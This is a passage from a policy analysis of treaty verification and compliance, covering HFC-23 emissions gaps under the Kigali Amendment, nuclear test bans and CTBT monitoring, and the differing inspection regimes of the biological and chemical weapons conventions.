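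China and India had already announced large reductions in HFC-23 emissions. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that global emissions should have dropped by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, but they rose. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that emissions peaked at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 in 2023. For 2021, the last year with complete reports, countries reported a total of 2,800 tonnes, while atmospheric measurements implied 15,500.

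About a third of the gap comes from eastern China. China reported destroying none of the HFC-23 from its HCFC-22 factories in early 2015 and 99.8 percent from 2018 onward. Yet Adam and colleagues estimate that eastern China emitted about 5,100 tonnes a year from 2021 to 2023, compared with 5,800 in 2015. Other known sources explain only a small part of the global discrepancy. Either the factories destroy less than they report, or scientists have badly underestimated some other source.

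The remaining two-thirds is difficult to trace because the monitoring network cannot detect emissions from India or much of Russia. India reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 factories in 2021 and 2022, and nobody can check that with atmospheric measurements. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* estimates the global gap for 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. Since a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, the gap is equivalent to roughly 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

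The tools that worked on CFCs are less effective here. Trade restrictions don't affect a waste gas that nobody is trying to sell, and a company gains no market by destroying it. A "practicable" standard is also easier to dispute than a limit of zero.

### The 2026 meeting in Kigali

When the parties met in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat reported that they had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers neither HFCs nor the gas still leaking from old equipment.

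The parties had more trouble with money. They approved US$695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, but only US$360 million of that is new, and the rest is left over from earlier years. According to allAfrica, the technology panel had estimated the need at US$1.23 to 1.69 billion, so the package covers between 41 and 57 percent of it. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reported that the previous package, at just under US$1 billion, was the largest ever.

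The smaller sum may simply mean that the previous package was larger than needed, though it could also be an early sign of erosion. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* reports that in 2025 the United States repeatedly called the previous package too high and predicted that the Fund would approve spending little more than half of it. The US$335 million left over gives that argument some support. A clearer sign of erosion would be developing countries starting to miss their HFC targets and blaming a lack of money, as Article 5 allows them to do.

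The parties also failed to agree on stronger licensing, better data reporting and measures against illegal trade, even as voluntary tools. They did not agree on new monitoring stations either, which could cover regions where HFC-23 may be escaping undetected. Governments accepted that the monitoring network has gaps but could not settle the arrangements for host countries. For now, the treaty's limits are tightening faster than the means of checking compliance are improving. Talks on licensing will continue in 2027.

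### Was the ozone problem easy?

Sceptics think the protocol succeeded because its problem was unusually easy to solve. A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the chemicals were a minor part of the economy. The expected benefits were also far larger than the costs. In 1988 the EPA estimated that following the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, or $3.6 trillion if the others did. Most of the estimated benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths far into the future, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the EPA would have had to underestimate the costs by a factor of more than 60 for them to exceed the benefits.

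The United States therefore had no reason to free-ride. In terms of the ten-state example, its own benefit from stopping exceeded its cost. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that many countries had cut CFCs substantially before the treaty's limits applied, and argued that the early protocol largely put into law what governments were willing to do anyway. This fits Downs and colleagues' judgement that the treaty was shallow.

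These arguments are strongest for the rich countries and the first few years. They do much less to explain why China and India joined. Both expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly, and they stayed out until the parties offered them money and more time.

Cheap substitutes were also not available in 1987. Companies had identified candidate chemicals a decade earlier, but they did not finish testing them or build factories until the treaty's limits gave them reason to expect a market. The technology panel then shared what each industry learned, and falling costs helped governments agree to earlier deadlines. So the treaty helped create at least one of the conditions that made later tightening easy.

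The Montreal Protocol benefited from some conditions it did not create. The CFC industry was concentrated, the United States stood to gain a lot from controls, and substitutes were chemically feasible. It seems that these conditions made a first agreement possible, and that the trade rules, the Multilateral Fund and the phase-out dates turned a weak agreement into a strict one.

Comparing methyl bromide with CFCs roughly separates the effect of the treaty's design from the ease of the problem, since the same parties controlled both under nearly the same rules. Farmers who used methyl bromide defended it, and unlike DuPont, they could not profit from a replacement. The parties still cut it to near zero for most uses, but more slowly and with looser exemptions. The design appears to have helped even without industry's support, though not as much.

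The treaty has never limited some ozone-damaging gases, including nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil on millions of farms, and dichloromethane, an industrial solvent. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that China's dichloromethane emissions rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. It also estimates that global emissions, if they stay at the 2019 level, could delay the recovery of ozone over Antarctica by about five years.

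## Case history: nuclear test bans

The rules on nuclear testing became stricter through separate treaties and national decisions, whereas the Montreal Protocol became stricter through procedures in the treaty itself. The strictest of the nuclear testing treaties has never entered into force. Even so, no country has openly set off a nuclear explosion since September 2017, compared with 178 explosions in 1962.

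Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, counts 2,058 tests in all. The table groups the yearly figures by the rules that applied at the time.

| Years | Main restriction | Tests in air, space or water | Underground tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | None until August 1963, apart from a voluntary pause in 1958–61 | 461 | 141 | 32 |
| 1964–1974 | 1963 treaty: underground tests only | 61 | 620 | 62 |
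| 1975–1990 | 1974 treaty: US and Soviet tests limited to 150 kilotons | 8 | 722 | 46 |
| 1991–1996 | National moratoria | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| Since 1997 | 1996 treaty: no tests, but not in force | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Nuclear explosions in the open air spread radioactive fallout across borders. According to *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary history by the doctors' campaign group IPPNW, protests over the damage to health and the environment led to the first test-ban treaty.

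The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried a voluntary pause in testing, which lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. France took no part and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and carried out 59 tests that year. The United States resumed too, and 1962 became the busiest year of testing on record.

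In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had discussed a complete ban but could not agree on how to check for underground tests. Aircraft and ground stations can collect fallout from an open-air explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a fully contained underground explosion releases very little, according to the United Nations. Underground explosions do shake the ground, but so do thousands of earthquakes each year, and seismologists in 1963 could not reliably tell the two apart when they were small. American negotiators wanted seven site visits a year. Soviet leaders offered two or three and suspected that the Americans would use any more for spying.

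This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections good enough to catch cheating also reveal too much. It was probably not the only obstacle. Weapons designers in both countries wanted to keep testing, and a treaty that allowed underground tests was much easier for their governments to accept.

The three original parties never tested above ground again. France and China, which did not join, carried out all 69 later atmospheric tests. France, which Australia and New Zealand had taken to the International Court of Justice, moved its tests underground after 1974, and China did the same after 1980. Both countries thus came to follow the rule without having accepted the treaty. But testing as a whole hardly slowed, averaging about 68 explosions a year from 1957 to 1963 and 62 a year from 1964 to 1974. The treaty sharply reduced fallout but did not prevent the nuclear powers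 from developing new bombs.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, equal to the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of nuclear tests but not their number. The Soviet Union carried out 186 tests in the ten years to 1974 and 242 in the next ten. American tests fell from 366 to 180 over the same periods, but most of that drop came before the treaty, since the United States was down to 24 tests a year by 1971.

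Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty then spent years in the US Senate because American officials argued over whether the Soviets were cheating. They had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic readings. Because of differences in the rock, seismic waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site than from Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could look larger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, which helped settle the dispute. The two governments added stronger verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that year.

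### How the moratoria led to a treaty

A country that stops testing on its own does not necessarily persuade others to follow. The Soviet Union halted its tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing and conducted 14 tests in 1986. The Soviets resumed in 1987 and conducted 23 that year.

The next attempt came as the Cold War was ending and neither side had much need for new warheads. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in October 1991, France followed in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed one in October 1992. Britain had to stop too, because it used the American test site in Nevada.

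Most of the nuclear powers had stopped testing before negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994. That supports the view that treaties often put into law what governments are already doing. France and China fit this view less well. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), countries agreed in 1995 to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, on the understanding that negotiators would finish a test ban by 1996. France broke its moratorium in 1995 to carry out six more tests, and China tested until 29 July 1996. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, writes that both countries announced that they needed final tests. Their hurry suggests that they expected the test ban to constrain them.

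The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size, for military or civilian purposes. India blocked it at the Geneva talks, where every country had a veto, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996.

### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

The CTBT will enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states all took part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, and they include every nuclear-armed state.

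Any one of the 44 states can block the treaty by refusing to ratify it. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force rule gave no small user of ozone-depleting substances a veto.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Several of these countries seem to be waiting for a rival to ratify first, and until they stop waiting, none of them can gain the protection of a binding treaty.

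The US Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, when the treaty needed two-thirds of the votes and got less than half. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Republican opponents argued that it would make American weapons harder to modernise and that other countries would cheat without being caught. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never had the votes. Vladimir Putin presented Russia's revocation of its ratification as matching the American position, and Russia remains a signatory.

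Membership has kept growing elsewhere. Tonga's ratification in 2026 made the treaty universal in the Pacific, as CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports, and brought the total to 179 ratifications. But the treaty cannot enter into force without the nine that are still missing.

Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, its signatories have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose. The five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, said in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose. The duty does not cover states that never signed, and it lapses once a signatory makes clear that it will not join. Because the first Trump administration declined to seek ratification, lawyers could argue that the United States is already free of the duty.

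The main practical loss from the treaty not being in force is on-site inspection. If it were in force, members could send inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. For now, the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, can only rehearse such inspections. It held an exercise in Jordan in 2014 and planned another in Namibia for late 2026.

### What the monitoring network can detect

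The signatories began building the treaty's sensors without waiting for it to enter into force. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of a planned 337 facilities are operating. Seismic stations record ground vibrations, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

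An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other and usually produces more shear waves. Comparing the two types of wave helps to identify an explosion and locate it. But a large chemical explosion produces similar waves, so the firmest proof that an explosion was nuclear comes from sensors that detect radioactive gases, such as certain forms of xenon.

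The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. After the largest, in September 2017, it narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres, about a tenth of the area inspectors would be allowed to search. Identifying radioactive gases from the tests was much harder. Fedchenko reports that sampling found radioactive xenon from the tests of 2006 and 2013 but not from those of 2009 and 2016. In 2017 South Korea reported finding xenon-133, but the CTBTO could not clearly link its own xenon readings to the test. Nobody doubted that North Korea had tested, partly because it announced that it had. It would be harder to prove that a government had carried out a much smaller test if it denied doing so.

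The network can detect explosions anywhere in the world of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It is more sensitive near old test sites, where scientists can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that such comparisons could reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less.

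A country can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Liang describes a 2012 study by the US National Academies that put the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt cavern, and the likely reduction in hard rock at 20 to 40. A muffled 400-tonne test in rock would therefore look like an ordinary one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The country would not know beforehand how well the cavity would work, so it would run a real risk of being caught.

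A country would also learn less from small hidden tests than from large ones. According to the same study, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and simple low-yield bombs, while those of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help improve some designs and test compact weapons. A country could hide useful work from the network, but probably not the full-scale test of a new hydrogen bomb.

### Replacing test explosions

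Governments once relied on test explosions to learn whether their bombs worked. Much of that knowledge now comes from computer models that scientists check against records of past tests. Scientists also use powerful lasers to recreate some of the conditions inside a weapon. In subcritical experiments, they compress plutonium with chemical explosives to learn how the metal behaves, including as it ages. These experiments don't cause a nuclear explosion because they stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off at least one more.

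These methods made testing easier to give up, somewhat as substitutes did with CFCs. The United States built most of the programme after it stopped testing in 1992, so the methods cannot explain why it stopped, but they do help to explain why it has not needed to start again.

The ban benefits some countries more than others. The United States has data from more than a thousand tests, and China has data from 45. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that America's rivals would therefore learn more from renewed testing than it would. This imbalance also makes the ban less attractive to countries that have tested little. India complained during the negotiations that the established powers could keep improving their weapons in the laboratory.

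The substitutes have also made compliance harder to judge. Countries carry out subcritical experiments in tunnels at their old test sites, and outside observers can find it hard to distinguish these experiments from a tiny nuclear explosion. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association says that the five established nuclear powers all take it to mean any self-sustaining chain reaction, but Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the line is technically difficult to draw and is not set out in any agreed text.

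### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that he had given the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy tests warheads, so he may have meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied any plan for nuclear explosions. Russia nevertheless responded by threatening to resume its own testing.

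On 6 February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the far west. He also said China had prepared for tests with explosive yields of hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

The public evidence is mainly a faint tremor in 2020. American officials put it at magnitude 2.75, and RCTWG (2026), a Californian group that studies earthquakes and tsunamis, compares this with 4.9 to 6.5 for Chinese tests in the 1990s. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the tremor was about 140 times weaker than the weakest of those tests. The CTBTO (2026) found two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, and could not tell what had caused them.

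The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR also found a signal, with compression waves that were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same, especially in recordings from a single good station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. One of its scientists told NPR (2026) that there was no strong, conclusive evidence.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible. They also suggest that the surrounding salt lake suits muffled tests. Liang notes, however, that China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, where muffling works less well. The United States may have secret evidence that settles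 the matter, but on the public evidence, either a small hidden test or an earthquake is possible.

If the CTBT had been in force in 2020, inspectors could have looked for radioactive gas and a cavity. Most of that gas would have decayed within months, so inspectors in 2026 would have much less to find. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, and it cannot request an inspection under the treaty, which its Senate rejected.

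By early December 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear explosions. On 30 September scientists in Nevada set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests, according to the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2026). In October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report that the Trump administration was pushing for the visits, while CNA (2026) reports that China first raised the idea.

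Visits could partly make up for the treaty's delay. In 2023 the head of the NNSA proposed that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which could show whether the experiments had stayed subcritical. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest allowing observed tests with yields below about 500 tonnes if the United States insists on testing. That would legalise the explosions that are hardest to detect, but it would also give every country a reason to prepare for them and replace a total ban with a limit that would require officials to measure yields.

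Meanwhile, the network is short of money. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports European concern about a budget that does not rise with inflation and about countries that have not paid their share.

### Would one test end the moratorium?

The moratorium arguably sustains itself, because each of the major powers has reason to fear that its own test would free the others to test. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up in knowledge. From 1993 to 2017, China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out 23 tests between them, but the United States, Russia and Britain did not resume testing.

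Suppose a country gains 2 from a nuclear test but loses 1.5 for each of its two rivals that tests in response. If both would respond, testing would leave it 1 worse off, so it does not test. Now suppose it believes one rival is already testing in secret. It expects to lose 1.5 from that rival's tests whether or not it tests, so only the other rival's response can deter it, and testing would leave it 0.5 better off even if that rival responds. An accusation can therefore weaken the moratorium even if it is false, provided the accuser believes it. In reality some deterrence would remain, because a rival that cheats with tiny explosions could still move on to large, open ones.

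Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the CTBT, argues instead in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that a single test by a major power would start a chain of others. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, gave a similar warning in August 2026, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The best historical support comes from 1961, when the Soviet Union broke a pause in testing. The number of tests worldwide rose from 3 in 1960 to 178 in 1962.

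Whether the moratorium survives a test depends largely on who tests and how openly. The 23 tests it has survived came from countries with far smaller test records than the United States or Russia, and China and France had said that theirs were the last. If China did test in June 2020, the moratorium has also survived a small secret test by a major power, though with more strain. None of this shows that it could survive an open, full-scale test by the United States, Russia or China. With so few major powers involved, one exit could be enough to pass the tipping point. A collapse might be slower today than in 1961, when countries had no simulations to fall back on and were still designing their first generations of hydrogen bombs. The first response might be a handful of tests instead of dozens, but even a handful would remove the other countries' main reason for holding back.

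## Case history: biological and chemical weapons

The nuclear test ban is not in force, although it has a worldwide monitoring network. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties since 1975 but has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent organisation that sends them. Both conventions grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and ban weapons that most people find repugnant. Comparing them is therefore about as close as history comes to a test of what inspections add to a ban. The test is still rough, because governments had reasons for inspecting one kind of weapon and not the other.

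### The Geneva Protocol and the split

Governments wrote the Geneva Protocol after the gas attacks of the First World War. It forbids the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but lets states make and store both. Many states joined on the condition that they could retaliate with the same weapons, so for them the protocol was only a promise not to use them first. VERTIC (2025), a London group that studies treaty verification, counts 147 parties. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined.

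In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with germ weapons before chemical weapons. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal without waiting for a treaty. His government regarded germ weapons as slow and unpredictable, and it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Chemical weapons were harder to give up. Armies had used them in battle and held large stocks, and few negotiators expected to agree on a ban without inspections. The biological treaty therefore came first, in 1972, and its parties promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which took another twenty years.

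So the biological ban lacks inspectors partly because governments thought germ weapons were hardly worth cheating for. The Soviet Union disagreed.

### A ban on purposes

Article I of the biological treaty prohibits states from holding microbes or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if the types or quantities have no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, and the treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax for vaccine research, but a government could not use such research to justify holding tonnes of it.

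The definition keeps the ban's scope from shrinking as science advances. When the parties met in August 2026, the chairman pointed to recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The treaty already forbids making such a virus for use as a weapon, so it does not need to be amended. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles, by contrast, did not cover gas released from canisters.

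The drawback is that inspectors cannot determine intent by counting vials. The US State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted health and biodefence research from work the treaty would prohibit.

The chemical treaty also bases its ban on purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals that companies and governments must declare. Inspectors use these lists to decide what to check. A new poison that isn't on them is therefore harder to monitor but still illegal as a weapon.

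### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep the treaty's records. By 1974 it had also created Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the network employed about 30,000 people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The treaty gave neither the Soviet Union nor the United States a way to check whether the other was complying, and some former insiders said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

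In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to demand an inspection. The convention lets a party ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the real size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed.

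American and British experts then visited some Russian sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before they had seen the main military laboratories. The State Department judges that Russia absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it and still has one today, which Russia denies. The unclassified evidence includes costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. But a defensive laboratory would need renovating too, so outsiders cannot tell from what the State Department has published whether Russia still has a weapons programme. The department also judges that North Korea has one, and has milder concerns about China and Iran.

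Russia has made accusations too, and in 2022 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. No party to the Biological Weapons Convention had used that procedure before, and only China voted with Russia. Neither Russia nor the United States has been able to disprove the accusations against it or prove its own, because no neutral body has the right to inspect the sites.

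### Voluntary reports

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly reports, which they call confidence-building measures. The reports now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons work. They are not legally binding, and *BWC confidence building measures* notes that nobody is formally responsible for compiling or analysing them.

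In every year before 2021, no more than half of the parties filed a report. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives totals of 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, about 60 percent of the parties. An online form has made filing easier, and Japan has encouraged governments to start with whichever sections they can complete.

More reports do little to improve checking. CBW Events describes broad agreement that the reports contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. In its reports, Russia regularly states that it has nothing new to declare about its biodefence research. China has never mentioned a past weapons programme in its reports, although the State Department says China had one until at least the late 1980s. The number of reports a state has filed can also be hard to establish. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that Iran had filed only twice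 since 2011. Five months later, the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), listed Iran among the states that had filed in at least three of the previous five years.

### The inspection protocol of 2001

After the Soviet revelations, most parties wanted a legally binding addition to the treaty. Negotiators began work on one in 1995, and by March 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have made states declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, let an international organisation visit a random selection of them, and allowed investigations when one state accused another of breaking the treaty.

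In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and said that rewording it would not help. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat. He also raised the familiar objection that inspections reveal too much, since visitors could learn the weak points of American biodefences and the trade secrets of drug companies. The United States also feared that the draft would weaken controls on exports of equipment that could be used to make weapons.

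The first objection was a serious one. Imagine a country that hides weapons work in one of 200 declared laboratories. Inspectors visit seven a year at random and have a 30 percent chance of noticing the work when they reach the right one. Their chance of finding it in any year is

7/200 × 0.3 = 0.0105

That is about 1 percent a year, or 10 percent over a decade. If the country uses an undeclared laboratory, random visits will never find it. American officials worried that such a country could then point to a clean record.

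Supporters, including the European Union, argued that mandatory declarations would force a cheating government to keep a false story consistent for years, while other governments compared it with satellite images, scientific papers and defectors' accounts. They argued that a single discrepancy could justify investigating a particular site, which would be much more likely to uncover a banned programme than a random visit. They did not expect visits to expose every programme, and valued them mainly for the background knowledge they produced.

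Which side was right depends on whether intelligence agencies would have had leads to follow, and the Soviet case gives some support to both. Western governments did have a lead in Sverdlovsk, and a right to investigate would have made the Soviet story about meat harder to maintain. But Biopreparat's institutes had real civilian work to show visitors. Critics also suspected that American officials did not want to explain secret projects of their own to inspectors. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that US agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could grow bacteria, both for defensive research.

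The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that without this rule the work could have continued, as several delegations wanted. Supporters of the nuclear test ban had got around India's veto by taking their text to the General Assembly, but nobody did this for the biological protocol. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it could still have created a corps of inspectors for everyone else.

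### How the chemical convention checks compliance

The chemical convention has much of what the 2001 protocol would have provided.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and in force | 1972, 1975 | 1993, 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Declarations | Yearly reports, not legally binding | Compulsory for weapons, weapons factories and many chemical plants |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
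| If a party suspects another | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | Also an inspection of any site at short notice |
| Trade with non-parties | No special limits | Bans or conditions for listed chemicals |
| If members cannot agree | One state can block a decision | A two-thirds vote can decide |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |

A state that joins the chemical convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The treaty regulates civilian industry through three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The first contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. The second covers chemicals, including weapon ingredients, that have some commercial uses. Chemicals on the third list,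 such as phosgene, can kill but are also raw materials for plastics and other everyday goods. Companies must declare listed chemicals that they handle above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants to check that the declarations are right and that nobody is making anything on the first list.

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared plants. But any party to the convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to particular rooms, but it must then make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

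No party is known to have used its power to demand an inspection. A government that does so may have to reveal the source of its suspicions, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. Deterrence could also explain why no party has demanded one, but Syria's conduct makes that hard to believe as a general explanation.

### Trade with outsiders

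Like the Montreal Protocol, the chemical convention restricts trade with states that stay out. From the beginning, parties could not supply non-parties with chemicals on the first list, and from April 2000 they could not trade chemicals on the second list with them. Exporters selling chemicals on the third list to non-parties must obtain a certificate from the buying government stating that the goods are for peaceful use.

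The threat seems to have mattered in Washington. The American chemical industry had helped design the inspection rules, and its main trade association warned that staying out of the treaty could cost member companies about $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it entered into force. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so trade was probably a supporting argument. The industry's position also differed from DuPont's, because chemical companies did not sell nerve gas and expected no profit from its disappearance. They wanted to protect their trade and reputation, and could accept inspections at a modest cost.

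Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it, despite the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea already trades little with anybody. This is what the theory of trade restrictions predicts for a state with an armed rival, because the lost trade matters less to it than the security it fears losing by joining.

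### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared chemical weapons, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes of toxic agents, most of which Russia and the United States held. Inspectors checked the stocks against the declarations and watched the destruction. The work was slow and expensive, because burning or neutralising nerve agents safely requires special plants, and people who lived nearby often objected. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the last deadline the treaty allowed.

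*Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, reports that all declared chemical weapons stockpiles have been destroyed. Destruction took longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed, but the other parties tolerated the delays because inspectors could see that the work was progressing. The biological convention also requires parties to destroy their weapons, but nobody verifies that they have done so, so it could not have handled a late state in this way.

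A state can declare only part of its chemical weapons stockpile, destroy that part under inspection, and appear to be in full compliance.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. According to Arab News' *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Russia and the United States pressed Syria to join, with American air strikes as the alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. According to SIPRI, the programme appeared to be gone by 2016, but OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions since 2014. Some of the attacks used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is not on the convention's lists. The convention still covers chlorine used as a weapon because it defines chemical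 weapons by their purpose.

The early investigators in Syria could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations then blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin that killed about 90 people in 2017. Later that year Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to block the renewal of that body's mandate.

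The OPCW's members bypassed the veto. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2021, after its investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, they voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organisation. Syria or Russia could have blocked both decisions if they had required consensus.

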